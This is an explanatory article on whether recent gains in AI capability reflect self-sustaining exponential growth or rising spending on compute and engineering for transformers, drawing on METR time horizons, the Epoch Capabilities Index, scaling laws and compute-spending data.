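# What explains recent gains in AI capability: exponential growth, or spending on compute and engineering for transformers?

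## What do the two explanations claim, and what does each predict?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly in the 2020s, especially the language models that answer questions, write software and work through mathematics. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that within four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Amodei has a commercial interest in this claim, but few observers dispute that AI has improved, though they disagree about the cause.

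The first explanation is that AI capability grows exponentially in a self-sustaining way, because a long-running trend persists, because general intelligence emerges as models get bigger, or because AI systems help to build better ones. The second is that gains are incremental and come from developers' fast-rising spending on computing power, data and engineering for the transformer, a network design from 2017. The difference matters most for forecasts, because only the first explanation predicts that growth would continue if developers cut their AI budgets.

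### Basic terms

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, developers feed it examples and adjust the parameters step by step to reduce its errors. The transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017, is the network design behind nearly all leading language models. It uses a method called attention, which calculates how much each fragment of text in view matters to each of the others and blends in information from them in proportion. A transformer can do this for all the fragments of a training text at once, so developers can readily use extra chips for bigger training runs.

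In AI, "compute" means calculation as a resource. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. A model's training compute is the number of FLOP used to train it. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) calculates this number for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. AlexNet went through a training set of 1.2 million images 90 times. Each time, it used 0.75 billion additions and 0.75 billion multiplications per image. That covers only the network's guesses, so OpenAI tripled the total to include the calculation needed to correct the parameters. The result is about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

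A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large body of writing. Post-training is all the training after that. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Inference compute is the compute the finished model uses to answer, which can be large when it reasons at length first. Developers also use compute for experiments, called R&D compute. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and most charts of AI progress plot benchmark results against time.

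### A shape and a cause

"Exponential" describes a curve in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, while spending is a cause of growth. Both explanations can therefore be true at once, and much of the public argument is mistaken on this point.

Suppose training compute doubles every six months because developers keep paying for more of it. If each doubling adds five points to a test score, the score rises by ten points a year. If the length of task the same models can finish grows with the square root of compute, task length doubles each year as compute quadruples. Growth is therefore linear on one measure and exponential on the other, with the same models and budget. The time horizon (the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate) measures task length, while the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score estimated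 from many benchmarks, behaves more like the test score.

The claim that capability grows exponentially by a dynamic of its own is stronger, because it requires growth in proportion to the level already reached, whatever the budget does. Amodei's policy essay shows how easily the two claims can be confused. According to the essay, scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute, predict "an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power". Developers buy computing power, so the industry's best-known user of the word "exponential" is, at least in that sentence, describing growth that depends on spending.

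### Three versions of the exponential-growth account

The simplest version attributes the gains to momentum. The inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed a "law of accelerating returns" for technology in general, and people who extrapolate capability charts reason similarly about AI. Philip Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, tells policymakers that the ability of AI to solve complex software tasks without human oversight "is growing at an exponential rate". Amodei wrote in January 2026 of a "smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities" behind the swings of public mood. Glenn Lockwood, annotating that essay on his website, thought this was a reinterpretation of scaling laws, like those that have kept Moore's Law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) alive. He has a point, since a trend line doesn't identify a mechanism. Momentum therefore explains the least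 of the three versions.

A second group of claims is about emergence, the idea that a large enough model acquires general intelligence, along with abilities that smaller models lack and that nobody could have predicted from them. Noah Smith, an economics writer, comes close to this in Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, where he calls it undeniable that AI is improving rapidly in every domain of cognitive capability. These claims depend on what general intelligence consists of. In Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, the economist Robin Hanson asks whether a general AI would be one that has learned a few key ways to "learn to learn", or one that has learned a great many particular things. In the first case, excellence in mathematics and coding should make everything else easier to learn. Hanson thinks the second is more likely. In his view,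 smarter people mostly have better brain hardware, which applies methods that humans share faster and more reliably, and he expects AI that excels at mathematics to take decades to spread through the rest of the economy.

A feedback loop could also accelerate progress. The statistician I. J. Good imagined an "intelligence explosion", in which smarter machines get faster at making themselves smarter still. This loop is now called recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that it has begun and that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, "driven primarily by AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he was proposing legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

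The strength of this claim depends on the kind of loop. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes Hyperdimensional in a personal capacity, distinguishes weak recursion from strong. Weak recursion occurs when a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, as iron tools helped smiths to make iron. Strong recursion would mean that a technology autonomously plans and carries out the development of its successor, which as far as anyone knows has never happened. Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion in AI and almost none of strong. Even strong recursion would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Smith argues that the outcome depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

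Amodei has drawn on momentum, emergence and feedback within a single year. These explanations are compatible, because a smooth trend could have one driver in 2024 and another in 2026. But evidence that the trend exists doesn't show that feedback is driving it. It therefore helps to ask which explanation a writer has in mind when they call progress "exponential".

### Two claims inside the spending account

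The spending account also combines several claims, and some could be true without the others. One is that money buys the gains, and Amodei again clearly states something very close to it. In *Dario Amodei — “We are near the end of the exponential”* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei stood by what he had called in 2017 the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". The hypothesis is that a short list of factors matters most: raw compute, the quantity and quality of data, the length of training, an objective that scales, and numerical stability. According to a summary by SmarterX, the "end" in the interview's title meant the endgame, in which AI systems saturate every benchmark pegged to human ability, rather than a slowdown.

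The other claim is that the underlying design has hardly changed since the transformer. This could be true even if the claim about money were false, because inexpensive ideas about data and training could have produced most of the gains on a fixed design. Spending could also produce gains while the design was changing, and OpenAI's 2018 analysis records a case of this. It found that training compute rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the game of Go by playing itself. Neither system is a transformer. Developers were scaling up by spending before the transformer mattered, so spending can be effective without a stable design, though a stable design may make it more effective now.

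Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University only partly belong on this side of the argument, where they often appear, because their subject is mostly how a technology spreads. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which were both transformative and "normal" in their sense. Narayanan told Tim O'Reilly, in *Is AI a "Normal Technology"?*, that advances in capability follow a different logic from adoption. He describes four successive stages: better models, product development, diffusion and adaptation, which takes longest. Capability could therefore grow exponentially without contradicting their thesis.

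In June 2024 the pair published an essay on scaling with the subtitle "Scaling will run out. The question is when" (listed in *At a glance*, the index of their work). But they do not treat each disappointing model as proof. When OpenAI's GPT-5 underwhelmed people in 2025 and interest in their essay surged, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) called the reaction strange and suggested that the converts had not understood the thesis. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that a future discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, would upset his framework.

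### The dispute in its first form: "AI and Compute"

The present argument largely repeats one from 2018. In May of that year OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a rise of more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, as under Moore's Law, would have produced a sevenfold rise. (AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) preserves the original post's figures of 3.5 months and a twelvefold rise under an 18-month Moore's Law.) Better chips explained part of the increase, but OpenAI attributed more of it to researchers who found ways to run more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. The company concluded that the world should prepare for "systems far outside today's capabilities", and its chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, cited the trend in arguing that artificial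 general intelligence might be near.

Ben Garfinkel drew the opposite conclusion from the same data in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, a guest post that he revised in February 2019. Observers already knew how much AI had improved. If they then learned that the inputs had grown much faster than they had thought, each unit of input must have achieved less than they had thought. On OpenAI's figures, compute rose 300,000-fold, which is about 18 doublings, while Moore's Law would have produced a sevenfold rise, which is fewer than three. Anyone who had assumed that AI compute kept pace with Moore's Law would have to cut their estimate of the return on each doubling to less than a sixth of what it was.

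Garfinkel also questioned how long the growth could last. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, had already argued that the trend would run into financial and physical limits within the decade. OpenAI thought the limits were remote, because the hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars, while the world's hardware budget was a trillion dollars a year. But OpenAI itself rounded the trend to tenfold growth a year, and if that growth came from spending alone, the largest runs would use the whole budget in five or six years. Garfinkel thought the pessimistic reading should be the default, because observers of other fields see fast-rising research inputs as bad news. The standard example is drug research, where "Eroom's Law" ("Moore" spelled backwards) is the observation that progress in new drugs has stayed steady while research budgets have grown exponentially.

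Garfinkel allowed for an exception. Suppose that independent evidence established how much compute a machine needs to match the human brain, that this amount would become available before growth hit its limits, and that having it would be nearly enough to train systems that do much of what people do. Faster growth in compute would then mean reaching that amount sooner, however poor the returns along the way. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make a convincing case for all three steps, but the exception matters because a developer in that situation could get less and less from each dollar and still achieve dramatic results.

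The 2026 argument has the same structure with larger numbers. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has become more expensive. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd considers whether Mythos, an Anthropic model with striking hacking abilities, marks a faster trend. He warns that it may reflect an unusually large rise in training compute that Anthropic cannot sustain.

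### Where the predictions differ

Momentum, emergence and feedback lead to different expectations, so the table gives each its own column.

| Observation | Momentum | Emergence | Feedback | Spending account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending growth slows | Capability keeps its old pace | Capability slows, because scale produces it | Capability keeps growing if the loop is strong enough | Capability slows |
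| An old and a new model have equal training compute | The new model is better | The two are about equal | The new model is better, thanks to methods that AI found | About equal, unless the developer also paid for better methods and data |
| Models grow larger | Abilities improve smoothly | Some abilities jump | No firm prediction | Abilities improve by increments |
| Developers do not train for a domain | No firm prediction | Gains carry over to it | Gains show first in AI research | Gains are small |
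| All inputs stay flat | Growth continues at the same rate | Growth stops | Growth continues, and speeds up if the loop is strong | Growth fades |

Emergence and the spending account make the same prediction about a slowdown in spending. Proof that progress depends on compute would therefore count against momentum and feedback, but not against emergence, the idea that scale produces general intelligence. Emergence and the spending account differ in what they predict about jumps in capability and about domains the models weren't trained on.

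If new models outperform old ones trained with the same compute, larger training runs can't fully explain the gains. But defenders of the spending explanation could still attribute the gains to spending on engineers, experiments and data. Unless they specify in advance which spending they mean, their explanation risks fitting any result.

The test with flat inputs has a similar problem, and no developer has run it. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, reported in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason. Ball replied that inference compute also counts. Anthropic's automated coding, experiment design and data generation all run on it, and every leading developer has expanded it enormously. The same difficulty arose with an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities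 accelerated* found a faster trend among models that reason before answering, and noted that they arrived in the same few months as more inference compute and heavier reinforcement learning. Faster growth in capability supports the feedback version only to the extent that it exceeds the growth in all of these inputs combined.

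## Is measured capability growing exponentially?

The two best-known measures of AI progress agree better than they seem to, although one has grown exponentially and the other linearly. METR's time horizon has doubled roughly every four months since 2024. Over much the same period, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, has risen in a straight line, by about 14 or 15 points a year. The two are consistent because a straight line on Epoch's scale corresponds to steady doubling on METR's.

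### How METR computes a time horizon

METR defines the length of a task as the time skilled people typically need to complete it, not how long the AI takes. It has contractors attempt the same tasks as the models. They are skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. According to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), they used 170 tasks and 13 models. The shortest tasks, such as picking out a suspicious file, took people seconds, and the longest were eight-hour projects such as speeding up code for graphics chips.

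Each model then attempts the tasks, and METR records how often it succeeds. METR's summary, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reported that the time a task takes humans strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. Models almost always completed short tasks and failed more often as tasks got longer. METR thought that AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using software tools) had more trouble stringing actions together than performing single steps.

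To reduce these results to one number, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% success on short tasks to near zero on long ones:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because the formula gives one half when t equals h. Suppose h is 16 hours and β is 1. The odds of success are then two to one on an 8-hour task and four to one, or 80%, on a 4-hour task, so the 80% time horizon is four hours. If β is the same for every model, the two horizons double in the same amount of time. If β is lower for newer models, meaning their success rate falls more gently with task length, the 50% horizon grows faster than the 80% horizon.

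METR's tasks are self-contained, so that people and models start with the same information. Most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

### The series and its doubling times

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's 50% time horizons for a run of leading models:

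| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* extends the series to April 2026, when it reaches 17 hours. That is eight doublings from GPT-4's four minutes, or one about every four and a half months.

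The pace has not been constant, however. METR's original trend, which starts in 2019, had a doubling time of seven months. METR noted at the time that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but the forum post *METR Time Horizons* points out that this estimate rested on only six models. In January 2026, METR published a revised set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1 (METR 2026), which lowered the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

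The models had not changed, but the revision lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Shortening the doubling time from 109 days to 89 raises annual growth from tenfold to seventeenfold. Both doubling times support a speed-up from the old seven-month trend, but neither is precise enough for a forecast several years ahead.

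### When the tasks ran out

A time horizon is reliable only if the model fails many of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could set only a loose upper limit on its ability. Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate. At a doubling every four months, that interval spans about 15 months of progress. METR called the measurement extremely noisy, and METR's David Rein told readers "we really mean it". METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded set of tasks as "nearly saturated".

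The problem was worst at the 50% mark. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, made this point in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in May 2026, when METR's figure of 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview alarmed many people on social media. He objected that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and that the same tasks would still have left plenty of room to measure improvement if METR had required 80%. A few months earlier, a commenter on *METR Time Horizons* had pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 showed no leap on the 80% chart, where it sat on a straight line through two earlier OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5.2. The 80% series was probably the better guide to the pace of progress in early 2026.

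The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* called for tasks of 16 hours to five days. It also criticized METR for not testing models inside Claude Code or Codex, the coding programs through which many engineers use them. On this view, much of the practical improvement during 2025 came from such programs and would not have appeared in METR's chart.

METR published its answer on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons still double about every 3.6 months.

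The models did much worse on work that required judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said the shortfall did not surprise him. The steady doubling therefore describes progress on work with checkable answers, above all software.

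### How Epoch AI builds its index

The ECI covers more ground. A single benchmark is useful for only a short time, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by joining many benchmarks together. They assumed that each model has one capability number, C, and each benchmark one difficulty number, D, and that

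score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α depends on how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and had a computer find the values of C, D and α that best reproduced them. Two models that never took the same test can still go on one scale, because other models link their tests.

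The formula uses only the gap between C and D, so adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would change nothing. Stretching the whole scale would also change nothing, provided that every α shrank to match. Ho and colleagues therefore had to set a zero and a unit, which they did using WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning benchmark. Epoch AI rescales the results again for the published ECI. A gain of 14 points is thus meaningful only in comparison with other gains on the same scale.

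Summing up a model in one number also hides its strengths and weaknesses. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests the use of images. Still, the best models' capability rose in a roughly straight line over time, even though the calculation did not use release dates or computing power.

### When progress sped up

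Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Models that answer without reasoning first have improved by 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, after which the best score rose by about 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

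The time horizon and the ECI both show progress roughly doubling in speed at some point in 2024. Their agreement is good evidence that the speed-up was real, since the ECI draws on many benchmarks outside software. The month is much less certain, and it affects the explanation. If the speed-up began in April, it came five months before the reasoning models that usually get the credit.

Since then, publicly available models have shown little further acceleration on the ECI. Zvi acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the doubled pace METR found at Anthropic depends on unreleased models.

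### How the scale sets the shape

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, reports a rule of thumb that connects the two measures: among the models METR has tested, about five ECI points go with one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If the ECI rises by 15 points a year, the horizon therefore doubles three times a year, or once every four months. Suppose that a model starts with an ECI of 130 and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes:

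| | ECI | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 130 | 15 minutes |
| After one year | 145 | 2 hours |
| After two years | 160 | 16 hours |
| After three years | 175 | 128 hours |

The ECI column describes steady, incremental progress. The time-horizon column describes an explosion. Yet both columns describe the same models.

Ho and colleagues found the same relationship more formally by fitting a straight line between their capability numbers and the logarithm of METR's time horizons. The line accounted for 85% of the variation. On that line, their trend of 0.55 capability units a year corresponds to horizons that grow 7.6-fold a year. Horizons growing at that rate double about every four months, though they give five months in the paper's main text.

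The ECI has a weak claim to being the natural scale, because its straight line depends on how its makers wrote the formula. If we define a capability number K as e^C and rewrite the formula in terms of K, every predicted score stays the same, so benchmark scores give no reason to prefer C to K. But K grows exponentially whenever C grows in a straight line. Naam says that the ECI was designed to reflect exponential growth in capabilities. This overstates the matter, since nothing in the calculation forces a straight line over time, but he is right that the index would turn one kind of exponential growth into a straight line.

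The time horizon at least has a real unit, hours of human work, so doubling it means twice as much human work per task. But it doesn't follow that the model is twice as capable. Suppose a model has a fixed chance of ruining a task in each minute's worth of human work. With a 1% chance per minute, it completes 69-minute tasks half the time. If developers cut the chance to 0.5%, its horizon doubles to 138 minutes, and if they halve the chance again, its horizon doubles again. Over those two steps, its reliability per minute rises from 99% to 99.5% to 99.75%, so progress measured by reliability is slowing down.

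Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no good scale exists for measuring AI capability. Establishing that AI is improving exponentially would require a scale on which each extra point always means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of extra heat, and benchmarks don't provide one.

A measure that OpenAI proposed in November 2026 supports Lewis's view. Log-perplexity is, roughly, how poorly a model predicts each next fragment of unfamiliar text after its initial training. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's models barely improved on it between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. METR's time horizons grew about 90-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Log-perplexity leaves out everything that a model gains from later training, and the philosopher Toby Ord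 suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. Even so, anyone who used log-perplexity alone would have concluded that progress nearly stopped between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

The claim that "capability is growing exponentially" is therefore too vague to test on its own. Researchers can test whether time horizons keep doubling at a constant rate and whether progress has sped up. The same speed-up appears as a faster rise in the ECI and as a shorter doubling time for time horizons, so people can agree that progress sped up in 2024 without first agreeing on a scale.

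### An exponential or the start of an S-curve?

Even a perfect series of doublings might not continue. Many technologies follow an S-curve, in which growth begins exponentially, slows as it approaches a ceiling and then levels off. In the standard version, the growth rate falls in proportion to the fraction of the ceiling already reached. Suppose time horizons follow this curve and double every four months at first. When they reach a tenth of the ceiling, the doubling time has lengthened only to about 4.4 months. About 13 months later, they reach half the ceiling, the doubling time is eight months, and the slowdown is obvious.

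A change from 4 to 4.4 months is smaller than the change METR caused by revising its tasks in January 2026. Time horizons could therefore be about a year from the middle of an S-curve and still look exponential in the best available measurement. A smooth past trend is weak evidence against a nearby ceiling, but this doesn't mean that a ceiling is near.

Forecasters have to rely on what they think is driving the trend. *METR Time Horizons* expected the doubling time to return to seven months in 2026 or 2027, because developers would soon be using so much of their compute for reinforcement learning that they could no longer expand it quickly. The 3.6-month figure from METR's November update shows no such slowdown yet. Another commenter on the post saw several curves in the 80% chart: stagnation after GPT-4, a rapid climb as reinforcement learning expanded, and a return to the earlier slope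 from a higher level. Successive S-curves can look like one exponential as long as developers keep finding new sources of improvement.

### Success on OpenAI's own research tasks

Benchmarks are artificial, but until recently outsiders had little other evidence of AI capability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reported how often coding agents succeed at the work OpenAI's researchers give them. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

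Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

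Unlike METR's figures, these describe real work, but they are harder to interpret. OpenAI estimated how long a person would need for each task, whereas METR timed people. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they learned what agents do well and delegated more of it, success would rise even if the models hadn't improved. The figures would understate the improvement if better models led researchers to delegate harder work. Some of the gain may also have come from running more agents for longer, since the median researcher's use, at OpenAI's list prices, rose 62% from September to October, reaching $2,400 a day.

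The agent also did not always succeed on its own. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in OpenAI's earlier data, from September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

### Naam's gap between the charts and the work

Naam used this kind of data to argue that the famous charts badly mislead people about what AI can do. He calculated that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, which had published a similar chart. Using ECI scores, he estimated that METR's benchmark would imply 80% horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own development, overestimated real task lengths by more than a hundredfold.

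The 16-minute figure already includes an adjustment in OpenAI's favour. Naam raised the success rate because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and because agents' tools sometimes break. He says his conclusions don't depend much on the size of the adjustment.

Some of the gap was predictable. METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert in the field may need as little as a tenth of the time, as Naam mentions. Allowing for the full tenfold difference would leave a three- or fourfold gap, about eight months of progress at METR's pace. Naam also credits the *AI 2027* team with warning that benchmark times and real times might differ.

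The rest of the gap probably reflects what METR's benchmark leaves out. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of the benchmark's limitations: computers can score every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, few punish mistakes, and few require careful use of a limited resource. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since success on OpenAI's messier tasks also rose quickly. But he and Naam are right that a 16-hour time horizon doesn't mean AI can do two days of someone's job.

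A gap of any fixed size is compatible with exponential growth, and Naam concedes that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. More importantly, he claims that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

A rough calculation from OpenAI's two published ranges suggests how Naam and METR could both be right. It places each range at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draws METR's logistic curve through the two success rates. The resulting 50% horizon grows from about 50 minutes in March to two and a quarter hours in October, doubling every five months, which is not far from METR's pace. The 80% horizon hardly grows, from about 13 minutes to 16. The two diverge because the odds of success improved more on the longer tasks, which made the curve flatter. However, two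 points are little evidence for a curve, and the 80% figures are far below the shortest task in either range.

The 80% mark is also very sensitive to bad tasks. If one task in ten is impossible as written, an agent must succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If one in five is impossible, it must succeed at all the others. Naam adjusts for this, but he has to estimate how many of OpenAI's tasks were impossible.

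## How does spending on compute turn into capability?

Developers buy or rent chips, use them for ever larger training runs, and get models that predict text with less error and score higher on benchmarks. Each year, frontier training runs cost about 3.5 times more and use five times more compute, while the prediction error falls by only a few percent. Whether the spending is worthwhile depends on how valuable a small fall in error is.

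### From money to training runs

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have increased their combined capital spending by about 70% a year since GPT-4's release in March 2023. The total was nearly $500 billion in 2025 and would reach $770 billion in 2026 if the trend held, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*. AI developers' own compute budgets have grown faster, from a much smaller base. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Its compute spending roughly quadruples each year, and OpenAI's triples.

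The table sets this beside Epoch AI's November 2026 estimates for chips and training runs.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Capital spending by the five companies | 1.7-fold |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold |
| Cost of training frontier models | 3.5-fold |
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5-fold |

Training compute has grown faster than the supply of new chips, partly because the leading developers have taken a rising share of that supply. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they had plenty of room to increase their share. Epoch AI expects growth in their compute to depend more directly on how many chips the world produces once their share is much larger.

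Developers also train for longer. Epoch AI found that, in the largest training runs since 2018, the number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of the run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. More chips and longer runs both cost money, and together they account for nearly three-quarters of the growth in training compute. Faster chips also cost more, but their speed has risen much more than their price. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, adjusted for inflation, and Epoch AI estimates its performance at roughly 200 times the P100's.

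### How much is money, and how much is cheaper computation?

A fivefold rise in training compute is a 3.5-fold rise in spending multiplied by a 1.43-fold rise in compute per dollar. Because these factors multiply, their contributions have to be compared on a logarithmic scale, where higher spending accounts for 78% of the growth and cheaper computation for 22%.

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) provides figures for a similar calculation covering all AI computing in the United States, including the compute that serves users. Korinek and McKelvey used estimates of data centres' electricity use to work out how many hours each type of chip could run, then priced those hours at rental rates. Spending rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, or about 2.4-fold a year, while physical computing output rose about 3.1-fold a year. Spending's share of the growth is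 again 78%.

The exact match is a coincidence, and the American figure is rough. Korinek and McKelvey held the rental price of each type of chip constant over time. If rents for a given chip fell, they counted some of the drop in the price of computation as extra spending. In their alternative estimate, based on worldwide chip sales, spending grew much faster, by 291% in 2024 and 166% in 2025.

Higher spending accounts for only about 56% of the growth in the total computing power of newly sold chips worldwide. That total grows 2.5-fold a year, while Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. The share is lower than for frontier training because chips improve at much the same rate for every buyer, so the faster a buyer's compute grows, the more of that growth has to come from money. With flat budgets, frontier training compute would have grown about 1.4-fold or 1.5-fold a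 year instead of fivefold. This strongly supports the first part of the spending account, that the growth in compute has come mostly from developers spending more.

### The scaling laws

It is harder to measure what the compute achieves. A language model learns to predict fragments of text called tokens. Researchers score each prediction by the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next. A probability of 5% gives an error of 3.0, and a probability of 22% gives an error of 1.5. The loss is the average of these errors over a large body of text, and it is the prediction error in the scaling laws.

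Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that error followed a power law in model size, in data and in compute, as long as the other two weren't holding the model back. When developers divide the budget well between model size and data, the law for compute is

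error = (k / C)^0.05

where C is training compute and k is a constant. Doubling compute multiplies the error by 2^−0.05, or 0.966, which removes 3.4% of it. Ten times the compute removes 11%. Halving the error takes 20 doublings, because 20 × 0.05 = 1, and 20 doublings multiply compute by about a million.

Error fell slowly as compute increased, but it fell predictably, so developers could now estimate what a larger run would achieve before paying for it. Amodei, who advised on the project at OpenAI, now ties exponential gains in capability to these scaling laws, but in the formula error falls as a small power of compute, not exponentially. Exponential gains would have to come from how fast compute grows or from how capability depends on error.

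Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind revised the recommended balance between model size and training data in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Kaplan's team had recommended putting most new compute into larger models, so that a developer with ten times the compute would use 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate.

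"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" attributes part of its disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model, so measurements taken early in a run, before the rate had fallen, made training on less data look worse than it was.

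Hoffmann's team tested their recipe with a model called Chinchilla, and the formula they fitted usually goes by its name:

error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

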